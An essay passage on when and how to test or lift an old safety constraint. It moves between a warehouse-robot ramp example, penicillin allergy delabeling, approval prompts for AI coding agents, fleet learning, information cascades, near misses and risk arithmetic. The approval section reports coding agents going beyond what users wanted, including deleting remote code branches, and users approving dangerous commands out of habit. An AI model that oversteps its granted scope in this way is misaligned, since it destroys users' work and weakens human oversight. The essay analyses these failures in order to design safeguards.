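Mentee could outperform this mentor because the mentor's random walks revealed where the rewards were. But a mentor who always climbs at 0.5 m/s reveals nothing about climbing at 1.5 m/s. Mentee might still try the fast climb if it believed the oil was unlikely, but it would be relying on its own guess. Cohen and colleagues say that Mentee's overall safety is not guaranteed, since it could generalise badly and destroy itself while acting on its own beliefs.

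An earlier result by Vanessa Kosoy, which Plaut and colleagues describe, comes closer to what the operators want. Her agent can learn to act optimally even with an imperfect mentor, as long as the mentor takes only safe actions and sometimes takes the best one. On a dry ramp, the mentor would sometimes have to climb fast, but a mentor who doesn't know that the ramp is dry can't be sure that this is safe.

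Asking for advice therefore passes the problem to the mentor, who needs some other way to check. Asking what the mentor would do brings out the mentor's habit, but asking why, and when anyone last checked, might reveal that the only evidence is a forty-week-old accident report.

### Old penicillin allergies

Doctors have a routine for checking whether an old penicillin allergy label is still right. About 10% of people in Europe and the United States report a penicillin allergy, but fewer than 10% of those with the label are truly allergic, according to *Implementing PEN-FAST for penicillin allergy delabeling in a high-prevalence population*. Estimates of the truly allergic share range from under 5% to about 15%, depending on the group tested. Doctors give patients with the label other antibiotics, which can lead to more drug resistance, more side effects and longer hospital stays.

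Many people labelled allergic to penicillin never were. *Real-Life Application of the Penicillin Allergy Decision Rule (PEN-FAST) Score*, a British case series, notes that most labels date from childhood, when a rash from a virus or a bout of diarrhoea can be mistaken for an allergy. Other people had a real allergy that has faded. Patients who avoid penicillin can't tell whether they are still allergic, or ever were, so doctors give selected patients a dose and watch for a reaction.

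To select them, doctors can use PEN-FAST, a score based on the patient's history. *Assessing delayed penicillin hypersensitivity using the PENFAST+ score* lists its criteria:

| History | Points |
|---|---|
| The reaction was within the last five years | 2 |
| It was anaphylaxis, angioedema (swelling under the skin) or a severe skin reaction | 2 |
| It needed treatment, or nobody knows whether it did | 1 |

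A total below 3 counts as low risk. Patients with no points have less than a 1% chance of a positive allergy test, and those with 1 or 2 points have about a 5% chance. Because allergies can fade, a mild, untreated reaction scores 2 points if it happened last year and none if it happened ten years ago.

A low PEN-FAST score is weaker evidence that a patient isn't allergic when real allergies are common in the group being tested. *Efficacy of the PEN-FAST score in a French cohort* compares results from several groups. In one group of 622 patients, 9.3% were allergic. The score flagged 71% of them, and about 4% of patients with low scores were allergic. In another group of 80 patients, 34% were allergic. The score flagged 70% of them, but about 15% of patients with low scores were allergic.

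### What happens in a supervised dose

*How to Define and Manage Low-Risk Drug Allergy Labels* reports that 96% to 99% of low-risk penicillin allergy labels were removed after an oral test dose. It also cites a review of 112 observational studies in which about 16 of 26,595 patients (0.06%) had a severe reaction to a test dose taken under an allergist's care.

In a randomised trial called PALACE, adults with a PEN-FAST score below 3 either took penicillin by mouth straight away or had the standard skin test first. *Risk of Self-Reported Penicillin Allergy Despite Removal of Penicillin Allergy Label*, a follow-up analysis, describes the direct dose as noninferior, meaning that it was not worse by more than a margin set in advance. Doctors could therefore skip the skin test for these patients and go straight to the supervised dose.

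The protocol of a pilot trial in intensive care, *Oral challenge vs routine care to assess low-risk penicillin allergy*, shows how closely staff can monitor patients. Patients take a single 250 mg dose and stay under observation for two hours, then repeat this before leaving hospital. Staff check for side effects 24 hours and five days after each dose, and again 90 days after the patient joins the trial.

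Nobody can take back a tablet once the patient has swallowed it, so stopping the trial early offers little protection. Safety depends on choosing the right patients and treating any reaction at once. *Evaluating penicillin allergy clinical decision-making tools to enhance penicillin allergy delabeling* reports that 54 of the 58 people followed after testing lost their allergy label. Two of the other four had passed a skin test and then reacted to just 50 mg of amoxicillin, a type of penicillin. One developed hives and itching after 30 minutes, which cleared up with antihistamines. The other began to cough and wheeze after 15 minutes and recovered with an inhaled drug. Both had first reacted more than 30 years earlier, so an old allergy doesn't always fade. PEN-FAST, a score for penicillin allergy risk, did not class either patient as low-risk.

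Direct oral trials usually exclude the patients with the most dangerous histories. *Implementation of PEN-FAST* (Tyagaraj and Hu, 2026), for example, excluded anyone with a history of anaphylaxis or an unconfirmed history. The good results therefore provide little evidence about the patients whom a mistake would harm most.

Delayed reactions are another gap in the evidence. They are the most common form of penicillin allergy, but they made up only a third of the group from which researchers developed PEN-FAST, and the PALACE analysis covered only immediate reactions, according to the French study. One of the 58 patients had originally developed hives seven or eight days into a course of amoxicillin, an allergy that a single dose and two hours of observation might not have revealed.

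After a successful trial, someone also has to update the record. Some patients keep their allergy label after a negative test, or get it back by mistake. The same could happen in the warehouse if one operator lifted the speed limit and another restored it from an old file.

The comparison has limits. Doctors can draw on thousands of earlier patients to estimate the risk, while the operators may have only one ramp. A patient also accepts the risk for their own benefit, unlike a worker who is walking past when the robot skids.

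### Approving out of habit

Software agents often ask people for permission, but people don't always read the request. In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, accepted 93% of permission prompts. By August, the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the requests may be harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. Users also rejected 39% of the plans that Claude proposed, so they don't approve everything.

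A controlled test gives better evidence. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on a coding task and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

Anthropic published these figures to justify making the classifier the default, and the testers were not working on their own projects, where they might have been more careful. But even if people were three times as careful with their own work, they would still miss more than half of the dangerous commands. An earlier version of the classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases where Claude went beyond what the user wanted, and Anthropic says the classifier doesn't replace careful human review of high-stakes systems.

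Human review can also fail for reasons other than tiredness. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with agents and users' files, and found that user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had switched to a mode that approved everything. In 31, the prompt showed a command without its effects, so the user couldn't make an informed decision. A request to run "python3 setup.py", for instance, looks routine, but the user can't tell from it what the script will do. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) notes that a prompt doesn't ensure that users understand the request, and that people pay less attention to warnings they see repeatedly.

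The agent should therefore not add a request to test an old constraint to a long run of other prompts. It could put the request to the engineer separately and list the records that the clean-up command would delete, along with where they and their backups are stored. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) proposes, as a hypothesis for future studies to test, that such previews lead to closer review and better decisions.

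The approval should also cover a specific action. In one of Anthropic's incidents, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (versions of some code), and the agent deleted branches on a remote server, though the user may have meant only the local ones. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites a review which found that permission given in advance may not fit a later context. If engineers approve the clean-up command while the archive has its own storage, that permission is out of date once somebody merges the storage again, so it is safer to approve one run on one folder.

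### Undoing the damage

Making the damage reversible helps if people miss most dangerous requests. *From Delegation to Action Approval* recommends checkpoints and rollback so that developers can undo unwanted effects rather than having to catch every problem beforehand. For the clean-up command, engineers can copy all the records to separate storage, which the PocketOS backups lacked, and restore the copy on a spare machine to check that it works. They can then let the agent clear one folder and compare the live records with the copy.

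Somebody also has to notice the damage before the copy expires. If the command deletes records that the company uses only for its annual accounts, a copy kept for 48 hours, or even a month, may expire before anyone notices they are missing. The engineers should compare the records with the copy straight after the trial and keep the copy until the next accounts are finished.

Some effects can't be undone. If deleting a customer's record also emails the customer that their account is closed, restoring the record won't unsend the email. Engineers can disconnect the mail server during the trial, but then they haven't tested what the command does when the server is connected. On the ramp, the operators can replace a broken wheel but can't undo a serious injury, so they should clear the area before the robot moves.

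## Learning from other agents that have crossed

If another robot has already driven up the ramp at 1.5 m/s, the operators may be able to learn from that climb instead of running their own trial. Their robot then avoids the problem posed by premise 2, the claim that only crossing the constraint yields evidence good enough to act on, but the other robot still had to take the risk.

How much the operators learn depends on how they find out about the climb. If they watch it, they see which robot it was, what it carried and whether its wheels slipped. If they read a record, they get only what somebody wrote down. If a colleague just tells them that the ramp is safe, they don't know for which robot or at what speed, or whether the colleague saw a fast climb or only heard about one.

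Watching has gaps too, because damage from the clean-up command may go unnoticed for months.

### Losing a fear by watching

People can lose a fear by watching someone else stay unharmed. Golkar and colleagues (2013), in *Other people as means to a safe end*, compared this with the standard procedure, in which people see for themselves that the danger has stopped. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Diminishing Fear Vicariously By Watching Others*, the experimenters showed 36 men a series of faces and gave them an unpleasant but painless electric shock on six of the nine showings of one face. The men then watched a film of the experiment in which that face appeared without a shock. One group's film included another person, who came to no harm, and the other group's did not.

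The men who had watched a person showed significantly less fear of the face. The experimenters then gave three shocks without warning, which can bring a lost fear back, but these men's fear didn't return. Golkar and colleagues also found that the result depended on seeing that the person was safe, not just on seeing a person in the film.

Being told that a hazard has gone works less reliably than watching others. In *Effects of verbal instructions and physical threat removal prior to extinction training*, Wendt, Hufenbach and colleagues (2020) found that instructions given beforehand helped people lose their fear faster but hardly affected how much fear returned 24 hours later. Removing the electrode that delivered the shocks added only a little. In children aged 7 to 9, however, telling worked as well as showing, according to the review *Watch and Learn*. The review also cites a study in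 which combining watching with first-hand experience reduced fear and avoidance more than either did alone.

Watching is also less effective against strong fears. In *Vicarious Extinction Attenuates Reinstatement of High‐Intensity Fear* (2026), watching the film reduced moderate fear straight away but had a limited effect on intense fear unless the experimenters waited 14 days before showing it.

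These experiments measured how much fear people lost, not whether they were right to lose it. Observers would probably have relaxed just as much if the film had been years out of date. An operator can change a robot's speed limit in a minute, so the harder question is whether another agent's safe crossing justifies the change.

### Fleets that pool their experience

Robots that run the same software can share experience in much more detail than people can. In *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), up to 96 robots practised a task and pooled their runs to train one policy, which all of them then used. Operators labelled each run a success or a failure. The robots never copied failed runs, but the software used failures to decide which parts of successful runs to emphasise in training. It took up to three seconds of observations from shortly before a failed run ended, searched the pool for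 successful runs that had passed through a similar situation, and gave the matching parts more weight.

This raised the success rate on a phone-packaging task from 79.2% to 98.3% in 120 trials on two robots that had contributed no training data. The lessons therefore carried over to robots that hadn't been through the experience. But the experiment measured task success, not safety, and no robot had to break an old rule to supply the data.

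Pooling experience should matter most where each agent can safely learn only a little by itself. *Experience Constrained Hierarchical Federated Reinforcement Learning for Large-scale UAV Teams* (2026) makes this point about drones in hazardous environments, where gathering experience is slow, costly and risky.

### When the other robot is different

Suppose a light robot takes the bend in the ramp at 1.5 m/s and stays on its line. In the simple friction formula, weight cancels out, so the floor should also have enough grip for a heavy robot with the same wheels. But a robot with a tall load can tip over as well as skid. If we ignore the slope again, it stays upright as long as

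$$\frac{v^{2}}{g\,r}\ \le\ \frac{w}{2h}$$

where $w$ is the distance between its left and right wheels and $h$ is the height of its centre of gravity. At 1.5 m/s on a bend with a radius of 0.5 metres, the left side is 0.46. If both robots have wheels 0.6 metres apart and the light one's centre of gravity is 0.3 metres up, its right side is 1.0 and it is in no danger. If the heavy robot's load raises its centre of gravity to 0.8 metres, its right side is 0.375, and it tips over on a perfectly dry floor. The light robot's climb was good evidence about the oil and no evidence about tipping.

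The survey *Networked Humanoid Intelligence* (2026) notes that robots with different physical capabilities can share knowledge only if their actions, models or observations are aligned first. The fleet of 96 avoided much of this difficulty because all the robots on a task could use the same policy.

A difference between the two agents can also strengthen the evidence. If a robot with worn tyres takes the bend safely, one with new tyres should manage it too. Miners used to carry canaries because carbon monoxide overcame the birds before it harmed people. Such an animal is called a sentinel, and it needs to be at least as vulnerable as whoever relies on it. Rabbits would have been useless as sentinels on Gruinard, a Scottish island that British scientists contaminated with anthrax during the Second World War. The Los Angeles Times' *Sheep as Guinea Pigs on Gruinard* (1987) reports that birds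 and rabbits survived there while the island remained unsafe for sheep and people.

Resemblances can mislead software agents too. In *When Not to Imitate*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave language-model agents records of past successes, then set them tasks that looked similar but needed different tools. Records of procedures raised a measure of the agents' confidence in the wrong tool by 47% compared with having no memory. Lin and colleagues then added to each record when it applies, signs of risk, things to avoid and ways to recover. This improved the success rate by up to 23.8% over other kinds of skill memory on AppWorld, one of their three benchmarks.

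A record of the clean-up command should likewise state how the storage was laid out and when somebody last checked. "Ran it at the other office, no live records lost" is dangerous advice if that office keeps its archive on separate storage and this one doesn't.

### When the failures are missing

A robot can't report a crash that destroys its radio. Suppose a manufacturer has one robot at each of 100 sites with similar ramps, and each robot makes one fast climb. Twenty skid, and crashes destroy the radios of 18 of them. The manufacturer receives 82 reports, two of which describe a skid, so the skid rate appears to be 2.4% when it is really 20%.

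More sites wouldn't help, because the same share of skids would go unreported. The manufacturer can correct the error by logging each attempt before the robot sets off. Head office would then know that 100 robots had started and 18 were missing, so between two and 20 had skidded. It could send someone to look for the 18, and should count them as skids until it hears otherwise.

In the fleet of 96, a local fault occurred every 22 minutes on average, and the system sent each run to training once it had a label. If operators in such a fleet labelled only the runs that ended normally, the worst failures would be missing from the training data.

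If agents store their reports in the database that the clean-up command sometimes deletes, the surviving reports will mostly come from runs that did no damage. Agents should therefore store their reports separately.

The agents that cross may also differ from those that don't. If operators allowed fast climbs only at sites where somebody had just scrubbed the ramp, robots at other sites can learn little from those sites' perfect safety record, even if every robot that climbed fast reported back.

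### When everyone is copying the same accident

If a hundred robots avoid the ramp because they all inherited their speed limit from one accident report, their avoidance provides no more evidence of danger than that report does.

Operators can tell whether several records describe the same accident if each record shows where it came from. *ExpGuard* (2026), a method for protecting language-model agents against corrupted experience, links every stored lesson to the run and the events that produced it. Operators could use such links to count accidents rather than records, although the method isn't designed for counting.

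The source of a constraint is harder to trace when agents learn it by watching others. *Watch and Learn* describes how young people learn to fear something from another person's fearful response. Robots can do something similar with a method that Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) developed in *Inverse Safety Filtering*. A robot using it infers other robots' constraints from actions that a safety filter, a kind of shield, has adjusted. They proved the method converges and tested it on four-legged robots. It is meant for coordination, but on the ramp a newcomer could use it to learn the 0.5 m/s limit from the old robot's movements, which wouldn't show that the limit is forty weeks old.

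Agents can end up following each other even if each one reasons carefully and has its own evidence. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) explains how. Suppose robots arrive at the ramp one after another, and oil and a dry floor are equally likely. Each robot has a sensor that is right 70% of the time. Each robot can also see how fast earlier robots climbed, but not what their sensors read or what happened to them. For simplicity, each robot acts on whichever possibility is more likely, and follows its own sensor in a tie.

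1. The first robot's sensor reads "oily", so it climbs slowly.
2. The second robot's sensor also reads "oily", so it climbs slowly too.
3. The third robot's sensor reads "dry". The robot infers that the first two read "oily", which makes two readings against one and leaves a 70% chance of oil. It climbs slowly.
4. The fourth robot knows that the third would have climbed slowly whatever its sensor read, so it learns nothing from the third. It is in the same position as the third robot was, and it climbs slowly as well.

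All later robots do the same, even if all their sensors read "dry". This is an information cascade. On a dry ramp, the chance that the robots eventually settle into this mistake is 15.5%, and adding more robots doesn't reduce it. If 100 robots shared their readings instead, the chance that most of the readings were wrong would be less than one in 10,000.

Robots could also make the opposite mistake and copy each other's fast climbs on an oily floor, but that is less likely to last, because somebody would soon notice a skid.

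Cascades are also fragile, as Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch emphasised, because they rest on little evidence. After the first two slow climbs, the chance of oil is 84%, and further slow climbs don't raise it. Suppose the operators then publish a reading of no oil from the instrument described earlier, which misses 10% of oily ramps and gives a false alarm on 5% of clean ones. The chance of oil falls to 36%, and the next robot whose sensor reads "dry" climbs fast. A single published measurement can therefore outweigh a hundred slow climbs, although real operators would want much better odds before letting a robot climb fast.

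Ratings can preserve an old mistake in a similar way. Denrell cites Le Mens and colleagues (2018), who argue that bad reviews last longer than good ones if people avoid poorly reviewed products and review only what they buy. Suppose wheels slip on 20% of climbs on each of two ramps to a loading bay. The first five reports for each ramp include three slips on ramp A and none on ramp B, so all the robots choose B. After another 100 climbs with 20 slips, B's recorded rate is 19%, close to the true rate, while A's is still 60% because no robot has used it since. This is the hot stove effect for a whole group, and a new robot that reads the ratings will avoid A without ever having slipped there.

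### When everyone waits for someone else

Suppose two companies use the same ramp with identical robots, and both believe there is a 30% chance that the oil is still there. If it is, a fast climb will do £2,000 of damage to the robot, so a test costs the tester £600 on average. If the ramp is dry, each company will save £1,000 by climbing fast from then on. Both can watch the test, so each gains £700 on average from the result, whoever runs it.

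The table shows what one company can expect to gain, after paying for any test of its own.

| | The other company tests | The other company waits |
|---|---|---|
| It tests | £100 | £100 |
| It waits | £700 | £0 |

A company that had the ramp to itself would run the test and come out £100 ahead. If it has a neighbour, it may do better to wait for the neighbour to test. Suppose each company gets one chance to test, they can't make an agreement, and they reason alike. They are in balance when each tests with a probability of one in seven, because waiting is then also worth £100 on average (a seventh of £700). The chance that neither tests is $(6/7)^2$, or 73%, even though the test is worth twice as much in total with two companies to benefit.

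If the saving were £800 instead of £1,000, the result would be worth £560 to each company. Neither would pay £600 for it, though it would be worth £1,120 to them together.

In *Strategic Experimentation*, the economists Bolton and Harris (1999) analysed agents that repeatedly choose between a familiar option and an uncertain one and can see each other's results. Agents are tempted to leave the testing to others. But an agent may also test sooner because a good result will encourage others to test, and it will then learn from their results.

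In *Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits* (2005), Keller, Rady and Cripps examined a version in which a single success proves that the uncertain option is good. They found that when strategies depend only on what everyone currently believes, free riding always leads to too little testing. The agents do better when they take turns and share the burden more equally. If they swap roles often enough, they can gather nearly the right amount of evidence, though still too slowly. On the ramp, a skid is conclusive and a safe climb may not be, but agents have the same temptation to wait for others to test it.

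The two companies can solve the problem by agreeing that one will test and the other will pay half the expected cost. Each then gains £400 on average, or £260 if the saving is only £800. If they have to repeat the test every few months, they can take turns. A company that owns all the robots can assign one to test, since it bears the losses and receives the savings. Payment should not depend on a favourable result, or the tester will have a reason to overlook a slip.

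These calculations leave out the risk to anyone else on the ramp. If a skidding robot could hit a worker who gains nothing from faster climbs, the companies may test too readily.

### Whose risk it is

Learning from a crossing that has already happened puts nobody in new danger, but arranging for someone else to cross endangers them. The case of the sheep on Gruinard shows why it can be hard to say whether this is fair.

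The island was closed for more than four decades after the anthrax tests. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *`Anthrax' Island*, a contractor laid 30 miles of hoses in 1986 to soak the contaminated ground with formaldehyde and sea water, and scientists then took soil samples, in some places down to bedrock. In April 1987, a defence minister told the British Parliament that an independent advisory group was convinced the treatment had worked well (Hansard, 1987). The group still wanted a demonstration, for itself and for the public, that farmers could use the island like any land on the mainland. Forty sheep grazed there from May to October while vets monitored them, and none caught anthrax.

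The group had a good case for using sheep. Soil samples had already indicated that the danger was small, and it was better to discover a mistake with a monitored flock than with a family. The organisers also isolated the sheep afterwards to protect other flocks in case they were wrong.

The sheep couldn't agree to the risk, and the island's future owners had more to gain from it than the sheep did. The advisers were already convinced that the island was safe, so the main purpose was to reassure people. This weakens the justification, because the safer the island had become, the less anyone could learn from the sheep. People who accept the use of animals for human benefit will probably find so small a risk easy to defend, but those who think it wrong to endanger an animal for someone else's sake may object to any risk at all.

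The farmer's son was exposed too. The Los Angeles Times reported that he went to the island every day to look after the sheep. Unlike the sheep, he could decide whether the work was worth the risk. The farmer told reporters he believed the island had no more anthrax spores than the mainland.

In 1943, anthrax broke out on the mainland, possibly from spores or a carcass that had crossed the water. The Christian Science Monitor reports that farmers there received compensation and that wartime secrecy kept the outbreak quiet. Compensation could make up for lost flocks, but the farmers had no chance to refuse the risk beforehand.

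A company that wants faster climbs should use its own robot for the test and keep other people off the ramp. If it pays a neighbour to run the test instead, it should first share everything it knows about the oil, including the accident report.

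## How much a harmless trial proves, and when a test is worth its risk

Suppose the robot has now climbed the ramp ten times at 1.5 m/s without skidding. These climbs are strong evidence that the oil is gone if oil would make the robot skid on one fast climb in five, but almost no evidence if it would do so on only one in a thousand.

### Counting harmless crossings

Let $p$ be the chance that one crossing causes harm. If the crossings are independent, the chance of $n$ harmless ones in a row is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound on the risk is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5%:

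$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. If the risk were higher than the bound, a harmless run that long would happen less than one time in 20.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication and might conclude that it never happens. They state the rule for $n$ above 30. For ten crossings, it gives 30%, while the exact bound is 26%.

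A hundred harmless climbs put the risk below 3%. Showing that it is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 harmless climbs, or 120 weeks at 250 climbs a week. A single skid would raise the number needed to about 47,000. The climbs also have to resemble the ones the operators care about, because 30,000 climbs with an empty robot don't bound the risk with a full load.

### Starting from a prior

The rule of three ignores everything the operators knew beforehand. If $q$ is the chance that the hazard remains and $s$ is the chance that a remaining hazard strikes on any one crossing, then after $n$ harmless crossings

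$$P(\text{hazard remains})=\frac{q\,(1-s)^n}{q\,(1-s)^n+1-q}$$

The table starts from a 10% chance that the hazard remains.

| How often a remaining hazard strikes | Chance it remains after ten harmless crossings | Harmless crossings needed to reach 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 crossing in 5 | 1.2% | 11 |
| 1 in 50 | 8.3% | 119 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9.9% | About 2,400 |

Operators seldom know how often a hazard would strike. If they think there is a 5% chance of a hazard that strikes one time in five, and a 5% chance of one that strikes one time in a thousand, ten harmless trials reduce the total chance of a hazard from 10% to 5.7%. Nine-tenths of that remaining chance is for the rarer hazard. At 250 climbs a week, the rarer hazard would strike about once a month, so the operators could finish their trials, lift the limit and have an accident within weeks.

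The 10% can be estimated from the cleaning method's record. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, give a formula for this. If a method has worked on all $n$ earlier occasions and nothing else is known, the chance that it works next time is $(n+1)/(n+2)$. If a cleaning crew has treated eight oily ramps and inspectors found no oil on any of them afterwards, the chance that the ninth is clean is 9/10, which leaves a 10% chance of oil. Littlewood and Strigini consider such estimates probably optimistic, because the new case may differ from the old ones.

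### Hazards too rare to test for

Aircraft software shows how quickly the numbers get out of hand. Littlewood and Strigini consider a program that has run for $t_0$ hours without failing and an observer who had no prior opinion of it. The chance that it runs for another $t$ hours without failing is

$$R(t)=\frac{t_0}{t_0+t}$$

After 1,000 hours without failure, the program therefore has an even chance of surviving the next 1,000. For an even chance of surviving a billion hours, it needs a billion hours of testing without failure, or about 114,000 years. A target this strict can be reasonable, because even at one catastrophic failure per billion hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years.

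Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long testers would wait for the first failure of a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. The average wait is more than a million years with one copy on test and 114 years with 10,000 copies. They add that a risk that changes over time needs even more testing, which makes an old hazard harder to check.

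A strong prior belief that the hazard is gone can make up for having too few trials, but then the trials contribute little. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, an observer who wants an even chance that a system will run for a million hours without failure, but will test it for only 1,000, must be nearly that confident before testing begins. That prior belief needs a scientific basis. For a rare and catastrophic hazard, most of the confidence must therefore come from knowing how the harm happens and checking that it no longer can.

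Some systems are easier to test. Butler and Finelli show that if a program receives only one input a month and testers can run each one in a tenth of a second, the expected wait falls to 16 days. They note that real-time systems such as flight controls don't work this way. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. The clean-up command may be one of the easier systems to test. At one second per run, engineers could run it 30,000 times on copies of the storage in a little over eight hours. But they would have to vary the folders, because 30,000 runs on the same folder would mostly repeat one trial.

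### When a near miss looks like a success

Some trials are harmless only by luck. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) define a near miss as an event in which chance helped avert a failure. They asked students, NASA employees and NASA contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions had led to a success, a near miss or a failure. Participants gave the near-miss manager ratings similar to those of the successful one. In further studies, people who knew about a near miss chose a riskier option than people who didn't. They felt safer without necessarily lowering their estimate of the probability of failure, so ordinary learning from data doesn't fully explain the difference.

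An invented example shows how much a near miss can matter. On an oily ramp, 20% of a robot's fast climbs end in a skid and another 40% in a slip from which it recovers. On a dry ramp, the wheels slip on 2% of climbs and never skid. The operators initially put the chance of oil at 10%, and on the first fast climb the robot slips and recovers. Their estimate falls to 8.2% if the log records only "no skid", but rises to 69% if it records the slip.

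NASA had recorded warning signs before it lost the space shuttle Challenger and its crew of seven in January 1986. The cause was the failure of a booster rocket joint that rubber O-rings were supposed to seal. Hot gas had eroded O-rings on earlier flights. Vaughan's *System Effects* describes how engineers and managers came to accept the erosion. Flights with erosion were followed by flights with less or none, which convinced the engineers that they had fixed the problem. Some incidents seemed too unusual to recur, while others became so common that they looked like normal operation. Each safe return strengthened the belief that the erosion didn't threaten the flight. Vaughan calls this the normalisation of deviance, and finds the same pattern in how NASA treated the foam debris that led to the loss of the shuttle Columbia 17 years later.

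The shuttle had flown 24 times without a disaster before Challenger's last launch. Even if all 24 flights had been alike and flawless, the upper bound on the risk would have been about 12% per launch, and the flights were not alike. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, engineers warned about low temperatures before the launch but lacked the data to persuade managers. In an appendix to the report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, the physicist Richard Feynman compared reasoning from past success to Russian roulette, where surviving the first shot is little comfort for the next. The design had not allowed for erosion, so he took it as a sign that something was wrong.

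But near misses can be evidence of safety. Sandman (2014), a risk communication consultant, distinguishes two situations in his column *Interpreting Near Misses*. If people know what share of near misses turn into accidents, every extra near miss is a warning. If they don't know the share, each near miss that ends harmlessly is a reason to think it is small. Sandman suggests that safety professionals usually have the first situation in mind and everyone else the second, though he has found no study that tests this. He also warns about hindsight. After an accident, investigators look for earlier near misses and almost always find some, but nobody catalogues the near misses that led to nothing.

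Sandman is right about the share, but the overall risk also depends on how often near misses happen. The table shows the estimated chance of a skid per climb after 1,000 fast climbs without a skid. When the share of slips that become skids is unknown, the estimate uses the same formula as for the cleaning crew. After 10 harmless slips, that formula gives the next slip a 1 in 12 chance of becoming a skid.

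| Slips in 1,000 climbs | If 1 slip in 50 is known to become a skid | If the share is unknown |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.02% | 0.083% |
| 100 | 0.2% | 0.098% |

If the share of slips that lead to harm is known, ten times as many slips means ten times the risk. If it is unknown, the extra slips hardly change the estimated risk. In that case, they are less alarming than a safety officer might say, but they are no reason to feel safer than after 1,000 climbs with few slips.

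People's response to a near miss also depends on how others describe it. In *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making*, Schneier (2015) quotes later work by Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin, who found that people underestimate danger when they see a near miss as a disaster that did not occur. Sandman reports that stressing how close the disaster came removes this effect but doesn't make people more careful than people who heard of no near miss. Operators should therefore decide before a trial how they will score a slip.

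### Deciding whether to test

Suppose the operators have a probe that always reveals whether the oil is there, such as a climb at a moderate speed with a sensitive slip sensor. If the oil has gone, which has a probability of $1-q$, they lift the limit and gain $B$. If it is still there, the probe has a chance $r$ of triggering it and causing harm $H$. The probe costs $c$ either way. Compared with keeping the limit, the test is worth running if

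$$(1-q)\,B\ >\ q\,r\,H+c$$

The cleaning crew's record gives $q=0.1$. If the robot has made the same climb 100 times on an oiled spare panel without a skid, the formula used for the crew gives an $r$ of 1/102, or about 0.01. If $B$ is 100 and $c$ is 5, in the same unit as $H$, the left side is 90. When $H$ is 10,000, the right side is 15, so the test is worth running. When $H$ is 1,000,000, the right side is 1,005, so it isn't. The two sides are equal when $H$ is 85,000. With an $H$ of 1,000,000, the test would be worth running only if $r$ were below about 1 in 1,200.

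The operators could also lift the limit without testing, but then they would take the full risk of driving on oil every day. If $H$ is 10,000 and there is a 10% chance that the oil is still there, which would almost certainly lead to harm, the average loss is nearly 1,000, compared with 15 for the test.

The rule assumes that the probe reveals the hazard without having to cause the harm. If harm is the only signal, direct trials are far more expensive. Let $x$ be the chance that a series of trials causes the harm, and let $q'$ be the chance that the hazard remains if every trial is harmless. A Bayesian's expected belief after the trials must equal the belief before them:

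$$x\cdot 1+(1-x)\,q'=q\quad\Rightarrow\quad x=\frac{q-q'}{1-q'}$$

Reducing the chance of oil from 10% to 1% in this way therefore carries about a 9% chance of an accident. This risk is the same whether the oil causes an accident one time in five or one time in a thousand, because the rarer hazard needs proportionally more trials. At an $H$ of 10,000, the expected harm is about 909 and the gain is at most 91, so the test is not worth its risk without a slip sensor, though it easily was with one.

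Cautious operators may want to use 95% upper bounds for $q$ and $r$ instead of best estimates. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that using such bounds in later decisions can backfire, and *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* explains that combining several bounds compounds their pessimism. In the example, eight clean ramps give an upper bound of 31% for $q$, and 100 harmless climbs on the panel give 3% for $r$. Their product is about nine times the best estimate of the risk. At an $H$ of 10,000, the right side rises to about 97 and the left side falls to 69, so the operators reject a worthwhile test and keep the old limit. It is better to estimate the probabilities honestly and account for the seriousness of the harm in $H$.

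### Putting a price on irreversible harm

The rule is hardest to accept when $H$ is a death. Many people think no amount of time saved on a ramp can make up for a death, so $B$ and $H$ have no common unit. A company can respect this view by first setting a ceiling on the risk of death. It might forbid any test with more than a one-in-a-million chance of killing someone, and apply the rule only to tests below that. The probe in the example has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing its harm, so if that harm were a death, the risk would be 1,000 times the ceiling. A ceiling of zero would be unworkable, because keeping a constraint also carries risks. For example, a patient with a mistaken penicillin allergy label may receive a worse antibiotic for a serious infection.

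Another objection is that a good average outcome doesn't help someone who is ruined by a single harm. A company that tests 1,000 separate constraints, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of harm, has a 63% chance of causing at least one harm. Savings elsewhere can pay for a wrecked robot, but if the harm would close the company, there will be no later savings. $H$ should therefore include everything the victim would have gained afterwards, and the company should add up the risk of all its tests before it approves any of them.

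No one knows $H$ precisely either. If plausible estimates run from 10,000 to 1,000,000, the test is worth running under the rule at one end of that range but not at the other. Arguing further about $H$ is unlikely to help. The operators will usually do better to make the probe safer, or to limit the damage it could do, until the rule gives the same answer across the whole range.

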